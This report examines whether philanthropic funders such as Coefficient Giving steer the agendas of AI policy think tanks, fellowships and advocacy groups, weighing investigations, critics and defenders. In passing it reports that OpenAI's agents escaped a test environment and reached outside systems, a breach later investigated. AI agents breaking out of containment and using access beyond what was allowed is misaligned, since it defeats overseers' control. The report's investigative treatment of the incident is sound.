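# Whether grant money shapes the policy agendas of AI think tanks and advocacy groups

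## Who funds AI policy groups and what it means to shape an agenda

Think tanks, fellowship programmes and advocacy groups do much of the artificial intelligence (AI) policy work outside governments and companies, and a few philanthropic funders pay for a large part of it. Critics say this money determines what the groups recommend. Funders and grantees reply that grants go to people who already held those views and come without instructions. Others think funders shape the field mainly through what they decline to support.

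This report is about each group's agenda, meaning the questions it works on and the policies it recommends. The quality of its analysis is a separate matter, because a think tank can do careful or careless work on a question whether it or a donor picked it.

### Funders and grantees

The largest funder by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff find and recommend promising grants. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff of its own and has given away more than $5 billion, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna.

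Coefficient advises on grants and Good Ventures pays for them, but the two are closely linked. Moskovitz and Tuna co-founded Coefficient. Tuna chairs its board and Moskovitz sits on it, according to Coefficient Giving's account of its governance. In 2025 Open Philanthropy said that the couple covered its operating costs and most of its grantmaking. Money can also reach a grantee through a public charity, a donor-advised fund or a social welfare organization (a type of US nonprofit with more freedom to lobby), so the name on the payment is a poor guide to who chose the recipient.

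Chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track for $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). AI is only one of those causes. The table gives rough estimates for AI safety alone from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum.

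| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn | Adviser and grantmaker, mainly with Good Ventures money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Adviser to wealthy donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Grant process that Jaan Tallinn pays for |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
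| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI |

Coefficient's share comes to a little over 70 per cent in 2025 and a little over half in 2026 when the smaller funds in the same digest are added. These are best guesses from public information. The 2025 total is probably too low, because the digest has 226 Coefficient grants for that year and Berger credits the technical safety team alone with more than 200. The 2026 total may be too high. In July 2026 Coefficient announced a $1 billion gift to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities (discussed in the forum essay *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*). Another billion for AI would use up the whole $2 billion and leave nothing for farm animals or housing. The estimates also mix policy with technical research, which took $157 million of Coefficient's money in 2025, and a figure for policy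 alone is harder to find.

Other donors gave over $100 million through Coefficient across all causes in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, roughly a fifth of that year's total, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), the announcement of its new name. These totals are weak evidence about AI, because most of the outside money in those two years followed recommendations in global health, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, wrote more specifically about AI donors in a footnote to an earlier version of its *Request for proposals* on AI governance. More than twenty other philanthropists had asked to hear about AI grants. Each gave far less than Open Philanthropy, and together they turned down most of what it recommended to them. It still expected their giving in this area to pass $50 million in 2024, and it estimated that all philanthropy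 against catastrophic AI risk came to under $200 million a year. If both estimates were right, these donors supplied more than a quarter of the money. They matter most for the kinds of policy work that Good Ventures prefers not to fund.

That share may grow quickly. Smith describes Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main channels for a large increase in giving that would follow stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. Berger roughly estimates that this giving would total $40 billion a year across all causes if the new donors spend a tenth of their assets annually.

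Some funders are open about the policies they want. According to the bulletin, Tallinn's priorities include data-centre certification, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. Other foundations have different concerns. The Ford Foundation's *AI Now Institute Inc* (2025) records $1,015,000 in funding for a research institute that studies concentrated power in the technology industry. Ford also belongs to Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations with $500 million to spend over five years, according to Cummings (2026).

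Among grant recipients, think tanks develop policy options and write them up for officials. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, for instance, works on AI standards, international governance and compute governance (governing AI through computing power, such as by controlling chip exports). Fellowships train people for policy careers. Open Philanthropy named the Horizon Institute for Public Service Fellowship and the Talos Fellowship as examples of what it might fund. Advocacy groups press for particular measures. Good Ancestors, for example, campaigns in Australia for policies to reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to it totalling $580,236 over two years.

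### Three forms of grant

General support is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records a grant of this kind to the institute in April 2025, worth $11.5 million over two years. General support is on paper the freest kind of grant, and defenders of the funders can fairly point to it, but it is also the hardest to get. In the later version of its AI governance *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving set a higher standard for general support than for other grants and expected an applicant's plans to follow closely from its past successes. An organization that wanted to change direction had to ask for project money instead. General support therefore goes mostly to groups whose record has already satisfied the funder.

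A project grant pays for a specific piece of work, such as a report, a training course or an incident database. The funder and grantee agree in advance on the question the work will address, though not necessarily on the answer. One award can combine project support with general support. Ford's grant to AI Now, for example, consists of general support for its research and project support for what Ford calls institutional strengthening.

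Some funders let one named person allocate a gift. RAND, a large American research organization, has received several such gifts from Open Philanthropy, to be spent at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) lists one of $10.5 million, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another of $2.5 million. Matheny divided both among a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund on emerging technology and security. He put a further $6 million into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center*. With a gift like this, the funder gives up control over the topic and relies on that person's judgment, though it may already have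 a good idea of how they will spend the money.

### Four ways money could shape an agenda

*Written conditions* are the easiest to check when they are published. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave that sum to Public First Action, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safety standards, and barred the group from using the money to influence elections. The condition applies only to Anthropic's money, so the group can still use other donors' money for that purpose. After Anthropic's first $20 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* traced at least $5.5 million that Public First Action had passed to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on election advertising. That money came from other donors, whom the group does not name, so reading Anthropic's condition alone would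 have given the wrong idea of what the group does.

*Self-censorship* occurs when a grantee avoids a topic or softens a conclusion because it expects a funder to object. This can happen without any condition on the grant, and the funder may never learn of it and might not have minded. Coefficient usually gives a new grantee $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then considers a renewal, possibly a larger one. A director awaiting that decision has an obvious reason to be careful, but the grant schedule doesn't show whether directors act on it.

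*Selection* means that a funder chooses grantees who already agree with it, so that they agree without anyone changing their mind. In its AI governance call, Coefficient ruled out governance work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks and advised applicants that familiarity with its general outlook would probably help them. But it accepted research arguing that a policy proposal is unworkable or unwise, and it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff. Coefficient therefore openly selects grantees by the topics they study, but if it also selects them by the conclusions they reach, it does so through the judgement of individual grantmakers, which outsiders cannot see.

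*Creating new organizations* goes further than choosing among existing ones. Berger writes that for many of Coefficient's best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or in effect incubate the organization. Coefficient's open call discouraged proposals for new organizations with broad aims, and when Coefficient closed the call, it moved staff time towards finding and filling gaps itself. In July 2026 it put Caleb Watney in charge of its US AI policy grants. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that had been an early grantee. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI will require capable institutions and that many of them "don't exist yet". Berger's letter warns against a funder who thinks it has all the answers and slots grantees into its own plan like subcontractors.

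Conditions and self-censorship are both forms of influence because they lead the grantee to work on or say something different from what it would have without the grant or the hope of one. Pure selection doesn't change what the grantee works on or says. A new organization is hard to classify because it has no earlier position to compare against and might not have existed without the funder.

### Why a snapshot cannot separate selection from influence

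Suppose forty groups apply to a funder, and twenty of them favour frontier rules, meaning rules against severe or catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. In case A, the funder supports eighteen groups that favour such rules and two that do not, and no group changes its position. In case B, it supports ten of each, and eight of the ten that did not favour the rules come to favour them because of the grants. In both cases, a later survey of the grantees would find eighteen of the twenty in favour.

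| Groups in favour of frontier rules | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Grantees, before the grants | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Grantees, after the grants | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Unfunded groups, before and after | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| All forty groups, after the grants | 20 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

Comparing grantees with unfunded groups at a single point in time can mislead. In case A, 90 per cent of grantees and 10 per cent of unfunded groups support frontier rules, a gap of 80 points. In case B the gap is 40 points. The gap is wider in case A even though the money changed nobody's mind there. The change over time distinguishes the two cases. Grantees' support rises by 40 points in case B and stays the same in case A, while support among unfunded groups does not change in either.

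The first thing to look for is therefore a group's positions before and after a grant, as recorded in dated reports, testimony and responses to government consultations. The earlier record has to date from before the group heard of the funder's interest. In a hypothetical case C, only twelve of the forty groups favour frontier rules at the outset. Eight more adopt that position when they hear that a rich funder is interested, and then all forty apply. From the day of the applications onwards, case C can look exactly like case A, although eight groups have changed their position in the hope of a grant.

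Unfunded groups are still needed for comparison, because events can change the views of funded and unfunded groups alike. If a startling new AI system appears in the same two years and eight of the ten unfunded doubters in case B also change their minds, the grants probably had little effect. The comparison works best when the unfunded groups resemble the funded ones, which rejected applicants ordinarily don't, because the funder had reasons to reject them. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance call drew more applications than its staff could handle, so it raised the bar and said it would now reject some proposals it would earlier have taken forward. A study could make a closer comparison between groups that narrowly missed out after that date and similar groups that got through before it. It would need the funder's own files on who applied and how staff rated them.

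Internal documents can show how a change in agenda came about. A strategy memo from before the grant application, a draft with a programme officer's comments, or an email in which a director drops a topic for fear of a donor would each be stronger evidence than a correlation between funding and agenda. But people who censor themselves seldom write it down, so there may be a good deal of self-censorship even where the documents show none.

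What happens after a grant ends is also informative, if the group survives. If the eight converts in case B return to their earlier views once the money stops, the grant was probably sustaining their new ones. If they keep their new views, the cause is less clear. The funding may have given them time to study the question and be honestly persuaded, which still counts as influence under the definition above, though few people would object to it. Or the group may have hired staff who hold the new view and remain after the grant runs out.

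Even in case A, where no one changes position, the debate can shift. Suppose half of the unfunded groups close for lack of money, one that favours frontier rules and nine that do not. Nineteen of the remaining thirty groups are in favour, which raises support from 50 to 63 per cent. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who study nuclear weapons policy, use the term perspective filtering for this effect, in which funding determines who takes part in a debate, whether or not it changes what they believe. A funder's claim that it never altered a grantee's view can therefore be true even if its grants changed which views legislators hear.

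## The case that funders have steered AI policy groups toward catastrophic risk

### Politico's investigation

The best-known version of this case is Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, which Politico published in October 2023, when Congress was working out how to regulate AI. He reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main lieutenants on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

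Bordelon presented the fellowships as part of a larger network. Open Philanthropy had also given tens of millions of dollars to think tanks that advise Washington on AI, including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He charged that this network was pushing lawmakers to put threats to human survival at the top of the AI agenda, which could displace more immediate rules that the leading AI companies might dislike.

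Much of Bordelon's evidence was public, such as grant records and the fellows' biographies on Horizon's website. Two less public documents give more evidence of intentions. In one, a Google document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Both organizations told Bordelon that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk.

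The other document was an email of 19 April 2023 from Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, to members of a policy network that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar had set up. Alstott attached a detailed licensing proposal, said he had shared it with about forty congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on AI risks. RAND confirmed the email, said the draft was unfinished, and denied that the money affected its recommendations. The email is good evidence that a researcher at a grantee was promoting a particular policy to Congress. It doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked him to, or that he came to favour licensing because of a grant.

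The fellows' role is also hard to judge. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI show at least two of them attending. But one senator's office told Bordelon its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about chips and science funding. A count of the offices with fellows therefore overstates how many had a fellow writing AI rules.

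### Displaced attention

The argument that runs through the investigation has four steps:

1. One funder pays for many of the experts whom lawmakers hear on AI.
2. That funder has a declared priority, catastrophic risk.
3. Lawmakers have only limited attention to give to AI.
4. So the funder's priority displaces others, such as bias, privacy and labour.

The main proponents of this view are AI researchers who study present-day harms. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. She thought that groups with her concerns were losing to a richer and far better coordinated network. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said people in the field sense that they get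 "one shot" before Congress moves on.

Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute had made a similar complaint that year in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, arguing that talk of existential risk distracts the public and regulators from concrete harms. Some in the AI ethics camp still make this argument, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

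Grants could steer the policy debate toward catastrophic risk even if no grantee changed its mind. Suppose a Senate office has time for ten expert briefings on AI in a year. Without the grants, four would be about catastrophic risk and six about bias, privacy or labour. The grants then bring to Washington three more experts who had already worked on catastrophic risk for years. If the office hears all three and still takes only ten briefings, the other subjects fall from six briefings to three. If it makes time for thirteen, they stay at six. This is perspective filtering, and how much harm it does depends on how much more time lawmakers can give to AI.

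Open Philanthropy stated its priority openly in its calls for proposals. Its grants and fellowships are also on record, but it is less clear that the people they fund make up "many of the experts whom lawmakers hear". Bordelon counted people whom Open Philanthropy paid for, but had no count of the others who briefed Congress. Other programmes, such as TechCongress, also place technology fellows there. Companies spend far more. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, put the federal lobbying of five large technology companies at nearly $69 million in 2022, while Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. The comparison is rough, because the companies lobbied on many subjects besides AI and a fellow inside an office may have better access than a lobbyist.

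Industry also tries to influence lawmakers on AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour AI and opposes those who want to regulate it. Obsolete, a publication on AI, quotes the policy strategist Dave Kasten as saying that congressional offices routinely mistake the super PAC's positions for OpenAI's.

The claim about limited attention needs more evidence than Venkatasubramanian's impression, and research on the public gives it little support. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms. But the finding may not apply to Congress, because it is harder for a committee to draft two bills than for a person to worry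 about two things.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) addresses the question more directly by looking at what governments did as talk of existential risk grew. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Its examples count against a strong version of the argument, in which lawmakers drop present harms altogether. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which attention to present harms grows but less than it would have without the funded network. Testing the weaker version would require sorting hearings, witnesses and bills by topic and by who paid the witnesses, then comparing the years before and after the grants.

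Work on catastrophic risk could take money and talent, as well as attention, from other AI issues. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records a complaint among AI ethics researchers that existential risk draws both away from social harms, although some people on the other side dispute that there is such an imbalance. The complaint about money is weak in the case of Good Ventures, which would probably have spent the same dollars on another of its causes, such as global health. The complaint about talent is more plausible, because a student who takes a fellowship on catastrophic risk might otherwise have worked on algorithmic bias. Venkatasubramanian pointed to the movement's recruitment of students, whose views he thought get "locked in place for a long time".

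### Undisclosed interests

Ethics watchdogs also objected to how the fellows were funded, a concern that does not depend on Congress having limited time. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft legislation on topics where their backers could gain. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the link to Open Philanthropy, and compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign policy experts in Congress.

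The financial and personal ties behind this objection are well documented. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

Stretton went further and described the fellowships as the AI industry inserting its staffers into Congress, which overstates the case. One fellow had just left OpenAI, but a foundation whose main donor owns shares in an AI company is not itself an AI company, and AI companies did not all want the same policies. Raji feared that licensing would lock in the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed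 it in June 2023 because it looked like picking winners. Grantees who promoted licensing therefore disagreed with a co-founder of the company in which Moskovitz had invested.

Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake into a nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites Forbes estimates that the stake was worth $500 million that November and was at most 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, 0.8 per cent would be worth more than $7 billion. Moskovitz no longer stands to gain personally from the stake, but his philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. A watchdog could reasonably ask fellows and think tanks to disclose that connection, whatever anyone's motives are.

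### A coordinated push for regulation

Critics on the right and in industry use much of the same material to reach a different conclusion. Raji and Venkatasubramanian feared that Congress would neglect rules on present harms, while the newer critics mostly want fewer AI rules and see the grants as part of a campaign to produce more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). By September 2026 several Trump officials were attacking effective altruism, the philanthropic movement closest to Coefficient Giving. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes those attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit wider worry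 about AI before it leads to new laws.

Some of these critics have undisclosed backers of their own. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, on a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". His group argues for the federal rules that OpenAI and the investment firm a16z prefer, and it does not reveal its donors, according to Transformer.

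The largest figures come from Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 summary of a report by a conservative advocacy group. It describes a single network of donors, front groups and "captive think tanks". Its headline figure adds $5.9 billion already spent to $37.8 billion in public commitments. The committed money could have affected what grantees have written so far only through their hope of receiving some of it. The group also attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient. Coefficient's AI safety grants came to roughly $400 million in 2025, so that total almost certainly includes global health and other causes. Neither figure measures what donors have spent on AI policy.

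The Washington Examiner made the charge more simply that September. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that Anthropic's allies back organizations that warn about AI. Grant records can show that someone backs a group. The word "behind" in the headline suggests that the backers also direct the warnings, but showing this would require other evidence, such as instructions or shared plans.

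The same gap appears in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation by the Stanford Review, a student newspaper. In July 2026, OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped organize it. The Review traced Encode's funding to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others, and found that one of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy. It inferred from these ties and the timing that the effort was premeditated. A letter of that size takes organizing, but people who had worried about such an incident for years had reason to act quickly without a donor's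 prompting.

*Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter piece by Amuse on X, cites even closer timing as evidence. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, staff of Encode and the AI Futures Project were among the first three people to share it, all within 15 minutes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for AI Futures in 2025. *Follow the Power* concedes that no document shows that Jaan Tallinn, the donor behind the fund, directed any of the posts.

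Critics have extended the charge to journalism. Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places fellows in major newsrooms. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, counts Tarbell among the groups that share Anthropic's concerns and benefit the company. Tarbell told Semafor (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*) that it keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work. If critics are right about Tarbell, the same donors help pay for the experts and some of the reporters who quote them. That would strengthen the displacement argument, but it wouldn't show that the experts or reporters were following donors' instructions.

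Lobbying records are firmer evidence of coordination. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) found that Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska within days of each other, and spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March. Soon after they registered, a Republican introduced a bill they supported that would require AI companies to publish safety plans. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to a legislator's campaign days before he introduced a similar bill. The timing has more than one possible explanation, since groups may hire lobbyists because they expect a bill as well as to obtain one. The two groups probably were working together, as allied lobbies often do, but the role of any philanthropic funder is less clear. A veteran of Open Philanthropy leads the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors.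 Encode's founder said in 2023 that most of its money came from Omidyar's philanthropies.

Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the most careful of that year's restatements, returns to the people in Bordelon's story using records from a freedom of information request. The records show that Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, brought Benjamin Buchanan from CSET into the Biden White House to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university. Buchanan later helped design restrictions on chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

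The hiring is documented, but the claim that Buchanan's policy served a donor's interest is a weak inference, because the support from Anthropic that the newspaper cites came years after his appointment and there were national security arguments for the controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner acknowledged that these ties do not mean CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. It added that some say this still gives wealthy donors' preferences a larger presence in policy debates.

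## The case that funders back people who already agree with them

Funders and grantees accept that donors tend to support people who share their concerns, and they use this to defend the grants. They argue that a grant can't have produced a view that an expert held for years before receiving it. They add that government badly needed people who understood AI, and that some of the money goes to people who don't share the funder's worries.

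### Convictions older than the grants

The clearest first-hand example comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as lukeprog, that based on his own reasoning alone, he has thought since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone dies or is "severely disempowered". His overall view, which partly defers to others who have studied the question, is more agnostic, and under that view he has not always considered this outcome probable.

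Berger and Oehlsen say in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety in 2015 and that Moskovitz did not invest in Anthropic until 2021. Muehlhauser was already worried about AI safety in 2010, so his concern can't have started as a cover for that investment. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called it "misguided" to think that financial interest motivated the funder, its donors or its grantees. He also argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller rivals, though many AI experts dispute that.

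But Muehlhauser was giving out the money. His history explains what Open Philanthropy was looking for and makes it hard to doubt his sincerity, but it is not evidence of whether think tank researchers took up catastrophic risk because grants were available. It is hard to tell whether a grant influenced Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. In 2020, Open Philanthropy made a grant specifically for his work, and Bordelon reported that he had "since advocated" licensing advanced AI. That order of events is equally consistent with Scharre reaching this position without the grant. What he wrote about regulation before 2020 would help show whether the grant influenced him.

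The training programme now called MATS has a better-documented history. In his 2025 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger recalls a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when MATS was a side project of some students who thought software engineers should have a summer programme to prepare for careers in AI safety. The students had the idea before they received the money. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. It mainly trains researchers, not lobbyists, so it is only a partial guide to policy groups, but it shows how a grant can greatly increase the number of people acting on a belief without changing the belief itself.

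Views also change for reasons that have nothing to do with grants. Berger writes that he was at first skeptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Each year he half expected progress to slow, but it didn't, and he now treats fast progress as the default. A think tank that turned to catastrophic risk in 2023 may likewise have been reacting to ChatGPT. But Berger spent those years working alongside people who were already worried. Many grantees also work in a field full of such people, and the same funder often pays for those people's jobs.

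### The shortage of experts in government

Defenders also argue that somebody had to supply the expertise. Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded and ran the Horizon fellowship, told Bordelon that government offices would ideally have permanent staff who understood new technologies, in large part so that corporate lobbyists did not overpower them. He hoped that programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. Critics and supporters of the network agreed that it had grown largely because Washington had so few technical staff.

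The arrangement was not new. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and the federal government, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science has long placed scientists there. Levine said that Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while Horizon's founders were still consulting for it. Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not steer fellows to particular offices. The offices evidently found the fellows useful, since the Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full time.

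This is a good argument that the fellowships helped. Without a Horizon fellow, a senator's office might have had nobody who understood the technology, or might have relied on a company's lobbyist. It is a much weaker argument that the money did not affect the agenda, and the shortage of expertise may even suggest the opposite. A fellow with unusual priorities will meet objections in an office with four other AI specialists, but where there are no others, the fellow's sense of which questions matter may go unchallenged. Senator Martin Heinrich's office stressed that senior staff supervise the fellows, but supervision is a limited check if those staff don't know the subject.

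The shortage also doesn't explain the choice of experts. A donor who only wanted Congress to understand AI could have paid for specialists in hiring discrimination or privacy. Defenders can reply that technical knowledge carries over between topics, so a fellow who came to Washington because of catastrophic risk can still help with a bill on deepfakes. That is probably true of many fellows. Bordelon asked Levine how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant, and asked Zwetsloot what share of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy. Neither gave the figure, which makes it harder to judge how independent Horizon was of its first funder.

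### Grantees who disagree with the funder

Levine also said, without giving a number, that many of Open Philanthropy's AI policy grantees "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". Two years later, Berger and Oehlsen listed support for experts "who disagree with us and each other" among the funder's principles and gave examples.

Two of the examples are papers on whether AI makes biological attacks easier, both from groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little or no laboratory training develop new pathogens. The other, from RAND, found that the models of the time did not substantially raise the risk of an attack. Open Philanthropy also gave the top prize in its essay contest on AI risk to a Forecasting Research Institute paper that strongly challenged the funder's own thinking. RAND's finding is especially useful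 evidence because a grantee nervous about its funder would have had reason to soften it.

The funder's own uncertainty also supports this view. In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote publicly that he did not know whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. A grantmaker that unsure could hardly have been ordering a particular policy. According to Berger and Oehlsen, Open Philanthropy gave its early grantees a lot of flexibility because of this uncertainty. The argument is weaker for recent grants, because by 2025 Berger and Oehlsen could name proposals they found valuable, such as California's SB 53, which they cite as an example of requiring large AI developers to adopt safety and security practices.

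All this disagreement is within a subject that the funder chose. The two biology papers reach opposite answers to one question, and paying for both sides makes the question more prominent. Coefficient Giving's governance call was open to skeptics of particular policies, but staff judged projects partly on whether they had a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. Someone who thought Congress should spend its time on biased hiring software would have struggled to meet that test. Berger and Oehlsen say they are typically skeptical of regulation that would do little about worst-case risks. They also often find proposed rules on smaller harms too restrictive, and those are largely the rules that Raji and Venkatasubramanian want.

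### Muehlhauser's list of critical statements

If grants made people timid, grantees might go easy on the AI companies Open Philanthropy had ties to. Around the start of 2025, Muehlhauser answered forum users who doubted that grantees spoke out by posting examples of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees criticizing frontier AI companies. A colleague had collected the examples, and Muehlhauser called them a convenience sample, meaning the colleague had picked ones that were easy to find, not a random selection.

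The list had about thirty links, mostly to posts on the social network X, including six by one researcher. It also included an open letter, signed by several grantees, on the right of AI company employees to warn the public. When a reader questioned some of the names, Muehlhauser withdrew two journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, because Open Philanthropy had never funded it. He stood by a third person, whose employer had received a grant. Two mistakes in about thirty are not many, but one would expect journalists with other backers to speak freely.

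A few real examples from a list like this are enough to disprove the claim that Open Philanthropy's grantees never criticize AI companies, or that its grants forbid them to. The list doesn't show how common such criticism is. Suppose a funder has 300 grantees and a colleague finds 20 who have attacked a company in public. The other 280 may have had no complaint, complained somewhere the colleague didn't look, or kept quiet to be safe. Several entries also came from the funder's own staff, and a personal post on X is weak evidence of what an organization is willing to publish under its name.

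The larger problem is that the grantees criticized companies such as OpenAI rather than Open Philanthropy, where the criticism may well have been welcome. Muehlhauser himself wrote that those who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should make their arguments "loudly and repeatedly", so a grantee risks little with him by calling a company reckless. A better test would be whether grants were renewed at the usual rate for grantees who had said in public that catastrophic risk gets too much money, or that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic compromises the field.

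It also matters which company the grantee criticizes. Moskovitz, Tuna and their foundation own no stake in OpenAI, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They do have the Anthropic stake, which Tuna said they moved to a nonprofit partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Criticism of Anthropic is therefore a somewhat harder test, and Muehlhauser's list linked to at least one critique of Anthropic's research.

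Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient funds and that runs on a $36 million grant, had investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. An investigation takes more commitment than a post on X, and this one is good evidence that Coefficient's money does not stop a group from examining a leading AI company. But Stan also noted that the next wave of safety funding is waiting on the AI companies' stock market listings. A group like Redwood may soon be asking for money from people whose fortunes are in OpenAI or Anthropic shares, and criticizing the company would then be much the same as criticizing the funder.

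### From sincere belief to an unchanged agenda

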